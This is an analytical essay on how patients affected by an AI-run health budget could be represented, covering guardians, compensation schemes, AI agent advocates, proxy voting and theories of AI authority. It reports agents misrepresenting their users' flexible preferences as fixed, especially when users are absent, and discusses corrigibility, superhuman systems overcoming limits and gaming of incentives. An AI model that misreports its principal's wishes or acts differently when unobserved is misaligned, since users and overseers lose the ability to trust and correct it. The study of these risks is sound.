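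Los Cedros is the clearest success, because the court stopped a specific project before it did much harm. Rights seem to help less when the damage has many sources. Colombia's Constitutional Court recognised the rights of the Atrato River in 2016, but illegal gold miners kept polluting it with mercury. Plaza Martín (2025), in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor*, compares the lagoon's crisis to the Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off. Supporters presented the 2022 law as a definitive solution, but it has created new legal problems.

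### What a patient could borrow from a river

The pregnant woman already meets Stone's three conditions: she can sue, a court will consider her injury, and any damages will go to her. Making her a legal person would achieve nothing, so only other parts of these arrangements might benefit her. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful.

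They also suggest making some AI systems legal persons so that people can hold them to account. They base this on maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship whose owners are out of reach. This would help people harmed by an AI system with no identifiable owner, but the woman doesn't need it because she knows where to find the health authority.

The region could appoint two patients' guardians on the New Zealand model, one nominated by the regional government and the other by residents' groups. One-thousandth of a £2 billion health budget would give them £2 million a year for lawyers and statisticians. If the law fixed that share, the government couldn't cut it after an awkward case. The guardians would do much of an ombudsman's work, but their main job would be to bring cases.

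They would still have to decide which patients to support. Stone noticed a similar problem with water. If the guardian of a stream sued a polluter and lost, the guardian of the whole river system might sue the same polluter. He suggested that the court responsible for the largest threatened system should probably hear such disputes. If the region followed that approach, the guardian of all its patients would outrank the guardian of one town, and might reasonably accept the closure.

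If anyone could sue, a midwife or a statistician could go to court about a pattern that the affected patients had never noticed. This would be valuable, but the precautionary principle, which won the case for the Los Cedros forest, would be of little use. The judges in that case could treat leaving the forest alone as the safe choice. Keeping a maternity ward open, however, may lead to deaths in another hospital, so the health authority could invoke precaution just as easily as someone suing to keep the ward open.

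The most promising idea is to make the authority pay for measurable harm, without requiring anyone to find a fault in the AI's reasoning. Stone's guardian would have combined losses too small or scattered for anyone else to pursue, such as those of the man who rents out rowboats on a polluted lake. In the health-budget case, combining losses would also make the harm easier to detect.

Suppose the woman's town has 400 births a year, and 1% of births in similar towns with a ward involve a serious complication. That rate would give the town four cases a year, but it has six in the year after the closure. This proves very little, because chance alone would produce six or more about one year in five. Now suppose a guardian adds up the figures for 25 towns of the same size that have lost their wards. At the 1% rate, their 10,000 births would include about 100 serious complications, but the guardian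 counts 150, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

The authority could still argue that mothers in the 25 towns were older or poorer than those elsewhere. This would be an ordinary statistical dispute, which experts could explain to a judge without anyone having to understand why the system closed the wards.

The guardian's figures could also support a claim that the women would lose individually. About 50 of the 150 complications were due to the closures, but nobody can tell which 50. Each woman has only a one-in-three chance of being among them, and a civil court normally requires her to show that the closure more likely than not caused her injury. All 150 would lose, and the authority would pay nothing for the 50 injuries. A guardian suing for the whole group could recover the cost of 50. At £300,000 per injury, that would be £15 million, or £100,000 for each of the 150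 women.

The United States has had a partly similar scheme since 1988. It compensates people who suffer listed injuries within a set time after a vaccination. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, and the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless there is evidence of another cause. A tax on vaccines pays for the scheme.

A court could also borrow Stone's idea of restoration. If reopening the ward would take midwives from a hospital that needed them more, the judge could order the authority to pay for an ambulance station in the town, or for rooms near the hospital where women could stay in the last weeks of pregnancy. Toledo's experience suggests that the law should define the trigger precisely. A right to "adequate maternity care" might be as vague as a lake's right to flourish, but anyone can check whether the rate of serious complications has exceeded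 a set limit.

The authority would sometimes have to compensate people harmed by good decisions. In the earlier example, closing a ward causes one death and a new stroke unit prevents four. The closure may be fair, but the bereaved family would still receive compensation. That seems reasonable, since the region as a whole has gained and can afford to help those who lost. The money should come from general taxation or the company that runs the system, because taking it from the health budget would harm other patients.

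The payments might also distort the budget system's choices. If it were instructed to keep payments low, it would have a reason to shift cuts from maternity wards to services such as heart-disease prevention, where harm appears slowly and is hard to count.

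## AI systems that represent individual people

An ombudsman, a guardian or a judge could help the pregnant woman by examining the health system's instructions, its data or the results of its decisions. None of them could follow its reasoning and propose a better plan, but another AI system might. An AI representative would learn what she wants, study the budget and argue her case, and it could work as fast as the system making the decisions.

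### The case for an AI of one's own

A capable AI representative for a patient could review a day's 5,000 budget decisions overnight and look for a way to keep the maternity ward's night shift by cutting something her town would miss less. A team of analysts for each patient has always been too expensive, but an AI representative might be cheap enough for everyone to have one.

Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, makes a broader version of this argument. The post responds to the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI replaces their work, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, call gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt thinks AI representatives would solve most of the problem. People could invest their savings as skilfully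 as any company. Their representatives would warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company, or voters of a democracy. A representative could even tell someone she was making a mistake by her own standards.

Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half and presents its proposals as quick guesses. They also depend on three demanding conditions: the representative must be about as capable as the systems it deals with, it must be aligned with its user (reliably pursue her interests), and she must have it before she loses her influence.

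### Agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who deals with both. Amazon is a go-between that takes a cut from buyers and sellers and largely decides what they see. A "platform agent", an AI agent that such a company controls, would do the same with far more intimate knowledge of its user. It could steer her towards products that earn the company money, and after years of learning her habits it would be hard to replace.

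They expect platform agents to dominate by default, because the big technology companies already have the users, the data and the money. Their alternative is the agent advocate, which would serve only its user and run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

To build agent advocates, developers would need capable models that the platforms don't control. A small firm could use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would be in trouble if the supplier changed its terms. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they want democracies to fund public ones. Governments would also have to provide affordable computing power, since the best agents will probably need more than a home computer for some time.

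AI advocates would need access to the platforms where people do business. Platforms have an incentive to block them, so regulators might have to forbid blocking and ensure that users can take their data with them when they switch agents. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would let shoppers use their own agents on Amazon, has a similar aim.

Finally, the agents need oversight. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that state what an agent can do and who is responsible for its actions. Clearinghouses, modelled on the systems that process card payments, would check transactions between agents for fraud, collusion and manipulation. A user could also tell her agent to deal only with agents of similar ability.

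Greenblatt doubts that open models can keep up with the best private ones, and worries that people would use open models to make biological weapons. Greenblatt instead proposes requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models under secure conditions, so that many firms could compete to serve users well. One commenter pointed out that the companies would still have more advanced models that nobody outside could use. Greenblatt also recommends more frequent releases, which would reduce that gap but not eliminate it.

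Kapoor and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal. One is that agents might never become reliable enough for wide use, an objection that looks much weaker now that lawyers and programmers use them routinely. They also concede that a firm selling agent advocates would face the same temptations as a platform, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. Running an open model on a private server keeps a company from interfering but doesn't prove that the agent is pursuing its user's interests. They answer that advocates would still be better than platform agents, which is probably true but a much smaller claim than Greenblatt's.

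### Voting by proxy

The simplest thing an AI representative could do is vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with people who own shares through investment funds. Fund managers usually cast the votes for those shares, and few investors want to vote themselves. In a Vanguard pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did so.

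Under their plan, each investor would answer questions about her views, and a language model would estimate how likely she is to support each shareholder proposal. The fund would weight each estimate by the investor's share of the fund. Suppose three investors own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a climate proposal at 90%, 40% and 20%. The estimated support is 45 + 12 + 4, or 61%. The fund could cast 61% of its votes in favour, or all of them.

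This is a sensible starting point because researchers can compare the predictions with investors' actual votes. Fulay and colleagues also hope that models will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had time to study the proposal. Those predictions would be harder to test, and the AI would be more than a delegate.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, extends the idea to politics. With AI proxies, voters could decide hundreds of ballot questions instead of a handful, or millions of proxies could debate and vote in a single legislature. A proxy would consult its voter when its estimate of her view was uncertain, and she could choose how often. The excerpt also gives a good reason for caution. People form political opinions partly by arguing with each other, so if their proxies do all the arguing, they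 may have fewer opinions of their own to represent.

A proxy vote would do little for the pregnant woman, because her agent could vote against closing the ward and be outvoted by the agents of people in other towns. She would do better if the agents could discuss the problem and work out a different plan.

### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents represent their users in discussions. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It then looks through the open discussions on a schedule she sets, joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her, and writes a short opinion on her behalf. She may not know the discussion exists. She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and it then interviews her about the topic before taking part.

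Any agent can propose a joint statement, and every agent ranks all the statements. Habermolt picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and counts how many agents prefer each one. A statement that beats all the others wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method gives priority to the clearest victories. When an agent adds a new statement, the software places it in the middle of the other agents' rankings until they reconsider.

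Users can edit the notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the software recalculates the result immediately. A weekly email shows each user a recent action by her agent that another AI model flagged as possibly misrepresenting her.

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions were more alike when agents wrote from their notes alone than when they had interviewed their users on the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where 1 means practically the same text. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

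Only 33 of the opinions in this comparison came from topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may have more unusual views. But agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as alike (0.747). Agents probably fill gaps in their information about a person with opinions the model tends to produce.

The winning statements were also vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement on ten of the site's discussions, with two AI models as judges. Habermolt's method produced the statements that best represented the users, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the users less well. In the health-budget case, every resident's agent could support a statement that maternity care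 should be within easy reach, but that statement wouldn't keep any ward open.

Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, eight ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys's account of what they learned, suggests that people don't bother to check when nothing depends on the result. A correction also doesn't change the agent's earlier contributions to other discussions, so an agent that contributes more leaves more mistakes for its user to find.

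Low and Duys add that an agent's interview can shape the view it is meant to record. A parent asked about children's mental health online will probably support banning under-15s from social media, but the same parent may oppose a ban if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. People could also manipulate the ranking by sending several agents.

The pregnant woman has much more at stake than Habermolt's users did, so she would probably check her agent more often. She could correct it if it misunderstood how far she was willing to drive, but not if it misunderstood the budget.

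### How much people tell their agents

An agent can only represent what its user has told it, and telling it everything takes time and gives up privacy. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to work out how much people would reveal. In their model, two people each want a certain outcome, which a number represents. Each agent starts from the AI model's default and moves towards what its user wants as she reveals more:

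agent's position = λ × what she wants + (1 − λ) × the default

The weight λ rises from 0 when she reveals nothing to 1 when she reveals everything. The joint decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person tries to minimise the squared distance between the decision and what she wants, plus a penalty for revealing information. Nobody reveals everything, because the penalty for full disclosure is infinite.

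Suppose two neighbours' agents have to agree on the longest acceptable drive to a maternity ward. The AI model's default is 40 minutes, and both neighbours want 10. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, and distances measured in units of ten minutes, each neighbour reveals enough to move her agent two-thirds of the way from 40 minutes to 10. Both agents ask for 20 minutes, twice the limit the neighbours wanted, because each neighbour leaves some of the explaining to the other.

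Now suppose one neighbour wants 10 minutes and the other wants 70. Each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away, and their agents move eight-ninths of the way. The decision is 40 minutes, the same as if they had stated their wishes in person and split the difference.

The model has only two people and one issue, but the result is worrying for a town whose residents mostly want the same thing. Each resident would have thousands of like-minded neighbours, and so even less reason to spend an evening answering an agent's questions. The decision would probably end up closer to the AI model's default. Easier interviews would help, since people reveal more when it takes less effort.

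Chen and colleagues also find that agents never match the two people's combined wishes better than direct participation would, though one person may do better. Agents are still worth using if taking part directly requires enough effort, as it does with 5,000 decisions a day.

### What gives an agent influence

An agent that knows exactly what its user wants still has to persuade the agents representing other people. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago published the largest test so far of what helps an agent do this, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The study began with simulated people, or personas, which a language model played from written life stories. An agent interviewed each persona and then represented it in a discussion with four other agents, while a separate AI system drafted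 the policy and revised it after each round.

In 1,000 early discussions, the agents wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. The personas were too easy to please. They found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups where nobody had represented them. The researchers therefore gave the agents a budget to divide among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

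They started 6,000 of these budget discussions and dropped 53 because a model refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947. They measured a persona's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched the persona's preferred budget. For example, if a persona wanted to split the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chose 30–30–20–20, a tenth of the money went to a different priority, so the match was 90 out of 100.

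The researchers randomly varied six things about each agent, and five measurably affected its influence. Agents had more influence if their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferred percentages. Stating those percentages honestly worked better than exaggerating them. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence. Agents using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large the least, while those using GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were about equal. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories had no measurable effect.

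Anthis and colleagues give the sizes of these effects for a second run of 6,000 discussions, in which all the agents used Google's Gemini models. The match between the group's budget and the persona's averaged 75.0 points when the persona had an agent and 68.8 points for groups on the same topic when it did not, a difference of about 6.2 points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words instead of five would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent. Going from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3.1 points, and using the best Gemini model instead of the weakest added 1.3. The differences between companies' models in the first run were larger.

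Some of these advantages would be easy to remove. Organisers could limit the length of messages, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, and it can misrepresent the user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that when users took part in a negotiation, agents presented a flexible preference as fixed in 17% of cases, compared with 3% when users were absent. This tactic barely improved the deals. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

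### What 746 people thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget, in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, the baseline, a single AI system interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone. The researchers excluded 68 people who failed an attention check, leaving 746.

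Participants liked taking part themselves best, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Agents therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI and taking part directly. They closed about two-fifths of the gap in ratings that participants gave during the discussions, 68% on a satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% on a questionnaire about the fairness of the process, where the remaining difference was small enough to be chance.

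Most participants thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but one said the agent had been "steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents were keener on having an agent. People changed their preferred budgets slightly more when they took part directly (by 15.4 percentage points on average) than when an agent spoke for them (13.9). Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

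These participants never held a discussion with other people. When asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, they split about evenly. They also had no real money at stake, and they could follow the topics, such as deepfakes and privacy.

The pregnant woman can't take part directly, so she can only have an agent or leave everything to one system. Between those two options, the study found a modest but consistent advantage for agents. However, it measured whether people felt well represented. The participant with the "steamrolled" agent could read the discussion and see that it was losing. If the woman couldn't follow the arguments about the budget, she might be happy with an agent that had given up her maternity ward and got nothing in return.

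### Stronger agents on the other side

The main objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025) is that companies and governments will have AI representatives too, and can spend far more on computing power than individuals can. Kulveit thinks this will put individuals at a greater disadvantage than they face now, when a large company can afford better lawyers. At the moment, both sides rely on human brains, so one clever person can sometimes outwit a corporation. That chance largely disappears if the person has a cheap AI model and the corporation has the most powerful one that money can buy.

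Kulveit also argues that coordination would give a company an advantage over individuals, even if every agent were equally intelligent. A company can design its agents to share information and pursue one goal, while the agents of a million individuals would pursue many different goals.

Some evidence already suggests that stronger agents get better deals for the people they represent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's employees for a week. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Sellers whose agents used the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average price. People with the weaker model didn't clearly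 notice that they were getting worse deals.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested bargaining over supply contracts. The best models came within 1.1 percentage points of the most efficient outcome, while basic models fell 9.0 points short, partly because they failed to reach deals. The best models were also better at exploiting a seller who was in a hurry. A woman whose baby is due in three months is also in a hurry, and the health authority can see her due date in her maternity records.

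One reply is to guarantee everyone a minimum. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals for baseline services and for credentials that would match agents of similar ability, but says a solution is unlikely to be easy. Kulveit's argument holds even with a minimum, because richer people and companies could still buy more. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they have. A guaranteed minimum addresses only the first, and some people still won't know how to use what they get. Matching agents by ability could work in a market, where a buyer can refuse to deal with a seller whose agent is too strong, but a patient can't refuse to deal with her health authority.

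A more ambitious reply is for the state to give every citizen an equally powerful agent. The agents would meet in a public forum with fixed rules, like a parliament. This would remove most of the inequality inside the forum, but companies would still have an incentive to get decisions made elsewhere. The plan also requires people to trust whoever supplies the agents. A commenter on Greenblatt's post warned that a government could impose the reasonable-sounding rule that every agent obey the law before its user, then rewrite the law to suit itself. Another commenter replied that powerful groups have rival interests, so some of them would resist such a takeover. They might, but Hungary's governing alliance had enough seats to write a new constitution without its rivals' support.

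Agents could also make it easier for individuals to organise. The agents of a town's residents could find out what the residents have in common and draft a joint position in an afternoon, while the residents themselves might need months to set up a campaign. Kapoor and colleagues hope that advocates will do this for users of online platforms. It should work best when people want roughly the same thing, though Chen and colleagues' result suggests that such people will tell their agents the least.

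Kulveit accepts that personal representatives would help somewhat, but thinks people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. That seems right, and it makes the objection less damaging to AI representatives in public decisions than in open markets. A law can't easily stop a company from buying a better negotiator, but it can specify which agents take part in setting a health budget and how much computing power each gets.

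### An agent for the health budget

Suppose the region has two million residents and spends a thousandth of its £2 billion health budget on agents for them. Each resident would get £1 worth of computing a year. If every agent reviewed every decision, together they would do ten billion reviews a day, nearly all of them duplicates.

It would make more sense to divide the work. A cheap personal agent would interview the woman about what matters to her, and her town of 40,000 people would pool £40,000 a year for a shared agent powerful enough to study the budget. But the shared agent would have to weigh her wishes against those of a retired neighbour who cares more about the heart clinic. One representative would again be serving many people with conflicting wishes, though it wouldn't also be working for the town that wants the stroke unit.

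The shared agent would need the same data as the budget system, including patients' records. Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that can look at material for a user and then provably forget it, and they apply this idea to paywalled articles. The authority could similarly let the agent study the records on a secure computer and take away only its conclusions.

Suppose the agent finds that the town could keep its night midwives by giving up a weekend X-ray service that few people use, and it asks the residents whether they would accept this. The woman can answer, although she couldn't have followed the search that led to the question. No human representative could offer her this trade, because finding it requires understanding the whole budget.

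She would still have to trust her agent's claim that the exchange would work, and she might believe it too readily because the agent is hers. The authority's system might reply that the night shift also needs an anaesthetist, and that the savings on X-rays wouldn't pay for one. If people could check that reply, they could settle the disagreement with a staff list and a calculator. But if it rested on forecasts that nobody could follow, neither the woman nor a judge could tell which AI system was right.

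If the towns' agents used different models, some towns would probably have more influence than others for no good reason. If the agents all used the same model as the authority, they might share its blind spots and accept its mistakes. The region could instead give every town the same model, from a company with no stake in the budget system.

The authority could still refuse the exchange. If the law only required it to receive offers from residents' agents, its system could process each one in a second and close the ward anyway. The law could also require it to publish every offer it refused and forecast what would have happened if it had accepted. Those forecasts would be hard to test because the refused offers would never be carried out. But if the authority also had to forecast the number of births on the way to hospital under its own plan, the town could compare that forecast with the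 actual number a year later.

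## Two views that reject representation

Ombudsmen, vetoes, guardians and AI agents would give the pregnant woman someone to speak for her once an AI system makes decisions that nobody can check. Two groups of critics reject this approach. One holds that people must never lose oversight of AI, and that planning for representatives already concedes too much. The other wants the most important decisions to go to AI systems whose good values would protect people even if no one represented them.

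### Knowing best and having the right to rule

Plato thought the wisest people should govern. The political theorist Robert Dahl called this idea guardianship and argued against it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Dahl's guardians are rulers, unlike the guardians courts appoint for people with dementia. To deserve their power, they would have to understand what is good for people, want to bring it about and know how to do it. Dahl thought that hardly anyone had all three qualities, and that experts usually had only the third, in one narrow field.

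Supporters of guardianship often point out that patients trust their doctors. Dahl replied that a patient keeps control even when she follows her doctor's advice, because she can refuse the treatment or go to someone else. Citizens under guardians have given up that control.

A superhuman AI system would weaken part of this argument. As Rost notes, it might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human ruler could have, and the case against guardianship would then need another basis.

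The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't give anyone a right to obedience. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but the neighbour doesn't have to do what she says. Estlund adds that political power needs a justification every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the moral experts are. Even if an AI system became so good at forecasting births that nobody could sensibly deny it, its forecasts wouldn't settle who should decide whether a maternity ward in a small town matters more than a stroke unit in a large one.

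Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if everyone agreed that the system was wise. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, or not being subject to anyone's unchecked power. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. In later work, Pettit argues that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. When a public decision goes against someone, she should be able to regard it as bad luck and not as the work of a hostile will. The woman whose maternity ward closed can't be confident that it was bad luck, since nobody can explain the closure to her, so by Pettit's standard she is unfree even if the closure was right.

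A representative wouldn't necessarily help. A human representative couldn't control the budget system, and an AI representative that the patient couldn't check would have unchecked power over her too. Representation could also make it politically easier to hand the budget over to an AI, because a health minister could promise every patient a guardian and a free AI agent.

### Rost's six tests

In April 2026, Rost turned these arguments into an evaluation of whether an AI system far more capable than any human could hold public authority. The evaluation has six tests, and a proposal that fails any of them is inadequate. Rost first tried each test on an existing institution with a moderate capability gap to find out what makes the institution work.

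| Test | Main question | Existing institution | Failure when the gap is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the justification for its authority? | COMPAS in criminal sentencing | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Depends on technical progress |
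| Non-domination | Can people contest and limit its power? | European Commission | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better design might fix it |
| Resilience | Does the rest of government keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better design might fix it |

None of these institutions is perfect. The Wisconsin court let COMPAS inform a sentence but not determine it, which makes sense only while judges can still reason through the case themselves. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned at once, but he lived among people who expected him to resign and could punish him if he didn't. Modern emergency powers have often remained in force after the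 emergency ended.

The European Union's system for protecting national powers is weaker than it looks. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object to a draft law within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review it but can then keep it unchanged. This first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal but said it did so because governments didn't support it.

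Rost then imagined an AI system with one limited task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Elected governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the system, and must regularly renew its mandate. The system also sincerely tries to do its job. Even under these favourable assumptions, four of the six tests find failures caused by the capability gap itself, however people build the system.

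Better design might fix two of the four. Using several systems that check one another could avoid a single point of failure. Subsidiarity is harder because a successful system tends to acquire more work. Legislatures may choose to give it new tasks, it may exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards, or the boundary of its task may be unclear. For example, a system that controls the health budget could reasonably claim the housing budget too, because damp housing makes people ill. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change for the first route, crisis rules written in advance for the second, and an independent body to decide where the boundary lies for the third.

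The failures of legitimacy and non-domination need new theory. Rost measures legitimacy partly by the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, that power must rest on reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. But citizens can't accept or reject reasons they can't follow. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but here the capability gap causes the domination and would remain after any reform. Rost argues that political theory lacks answers to these problems because theorists never had to consider rulers whose reasoning was beyond the people they ruled.

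Accountability and corrigibility depend mainly on technical progress, but corrigibility also involves a paradox, because a superhuman system that can be corrected must accept limits it could overcome. Either it wants to accept them, which means that someone has already solved the alignment problem, or engineers have built limits that no amount of intelligence can defeat, which nobody has shown how to do. A system too weak to escape isn't the kind Rost is asking about. Rost also leaves open the hopeful possibility that a capable system might accept correction because it sees that people's trust helps it govern well.

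### Why the checks fail together

A central bank that explains its reasoning poorly still has to answer to legislators, so one check can work when another doesn't. If three checks each miss one bad decision in five, and they fail independently, only one bad decision in 125 gets past all three.

Rost's most useful finding is that this independence disappears when the capability gap is extreme. People need to understand a decision to judge its justification, question the system about it and contest it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination therefore all suffer at once when people lack that understanding. In the example, a bad decision that gets past one check would then get past the others too, so one in five bad decisions would get through instead of one in 125. A fourth or fifth check that relies on the same understanding would not catch any more of them.

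Rost considers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, and replies that the tests aren't rigged because they gave varied results for existing institutions. This is only partly convincing. People run or can understand all of those institutions, so their results don't show whether it is fair to demand comprehensible reasons from a system whose whole advantage is that it can think of things people can't. The argument about failing together doesn't depend on that demand, and it should worry anyone who wants to catch mistakes, including someone who cares only about results.

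The evaluation supports the concerns behind the first view more than its conclusion. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, wants institutions ready in case attempts to prevent unsafe superintelligence fail, and sees no conflict between preparing and preventing. Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another and limiting them to areas where people can judge the results. These areas would probably include maternity care but might not include heart disease prevention.

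### Political commitments to human control

In late November 2026, the first view became official British policy, at least as a principle. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, with four guardrails:

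- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail contains both parts of meaningful oversight, understanding and power, but Burnham's own advisers doubt that anyone can guarantee it. The AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced AI, wrote to him the day before he spoke. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

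AI companies also say they want people to stay in charge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", as EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is more radical than human review because it would limit the capability gap itself. But the limits would be "evolving", and developers could pass each threshold by showing that they had sufficient safeguards. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but a limit that moves as AI improves could allow almost anything, depending on who moves it.

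*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

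The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Officials could limit how fast a company's models improve and require it to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. When the sponsors published an outline in November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) described it as a minimum that states could add to.

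A more absolute proposal is the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna planned the bill, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

These bills mainly concern how companies develop and release powerful models. They would do less to regulate a health authority that uses an approved model to run its budget. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, but a ward closure that follows from the authority's instructions might not count as unintended.

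### Oversight on paper

A law can require an official to approve every decision, but it can't make her understand what she is approving. Suppose the region requires a human to approve each of the budget system's 5,000 daily decisions, and the twenty reviewers approve them all. After 250 working days, the authority has complied with the law and has records of 1.25 million human approvals, but nobody has more control over the budget than before.

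Oversight of this kind can be worse than none, because it reassures the public and gives the authority twenty people to blame if something goes wrong. It may also develop without anyone choosing it, since the reviewers can stop using their power without anyone taking it from them. A House of Lords Library briefing, quoted by the campaign group PauseAI, uses the term "passive loss of control" for what could happen if people stopped exercising proper control over AI.

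Supporters of the first view can consistently reply that the use of any AI system that people can't really oversee should be forbidden. A strict reading of Article 14 of the EU AI Act would have this effect for high-risk systems. The region could then use AI only for plans that its staff can follow.

The reply is good, but following it can lead to more deaths. If the unrestricted system prevented 200 deaths a year compared with the old human-run budget, and a simpler system whose plans the staff can follow prevented 120, real oversight would mean 80 more deaths a year. A region might reasonably accept that to keep the ability to notice and reverse a serious mistake, but its politicians would have to defend the choice to the families affected. If AI systems improved faster than people's ability to follow them, the number of additional deaths would rise every year, and so would the pressure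 to loosen the rule.

A ban also has to hold everywhere. If one region's government abandons it, the residents need some protection, and so do people whose government never had a ban. The first view gives good reasons not to hand over decisions that nobody can check. But it offers much less to people already living with the results of such decisions, so it doesn't justify refusing to plan for them.

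### The case for handing decisions to AI

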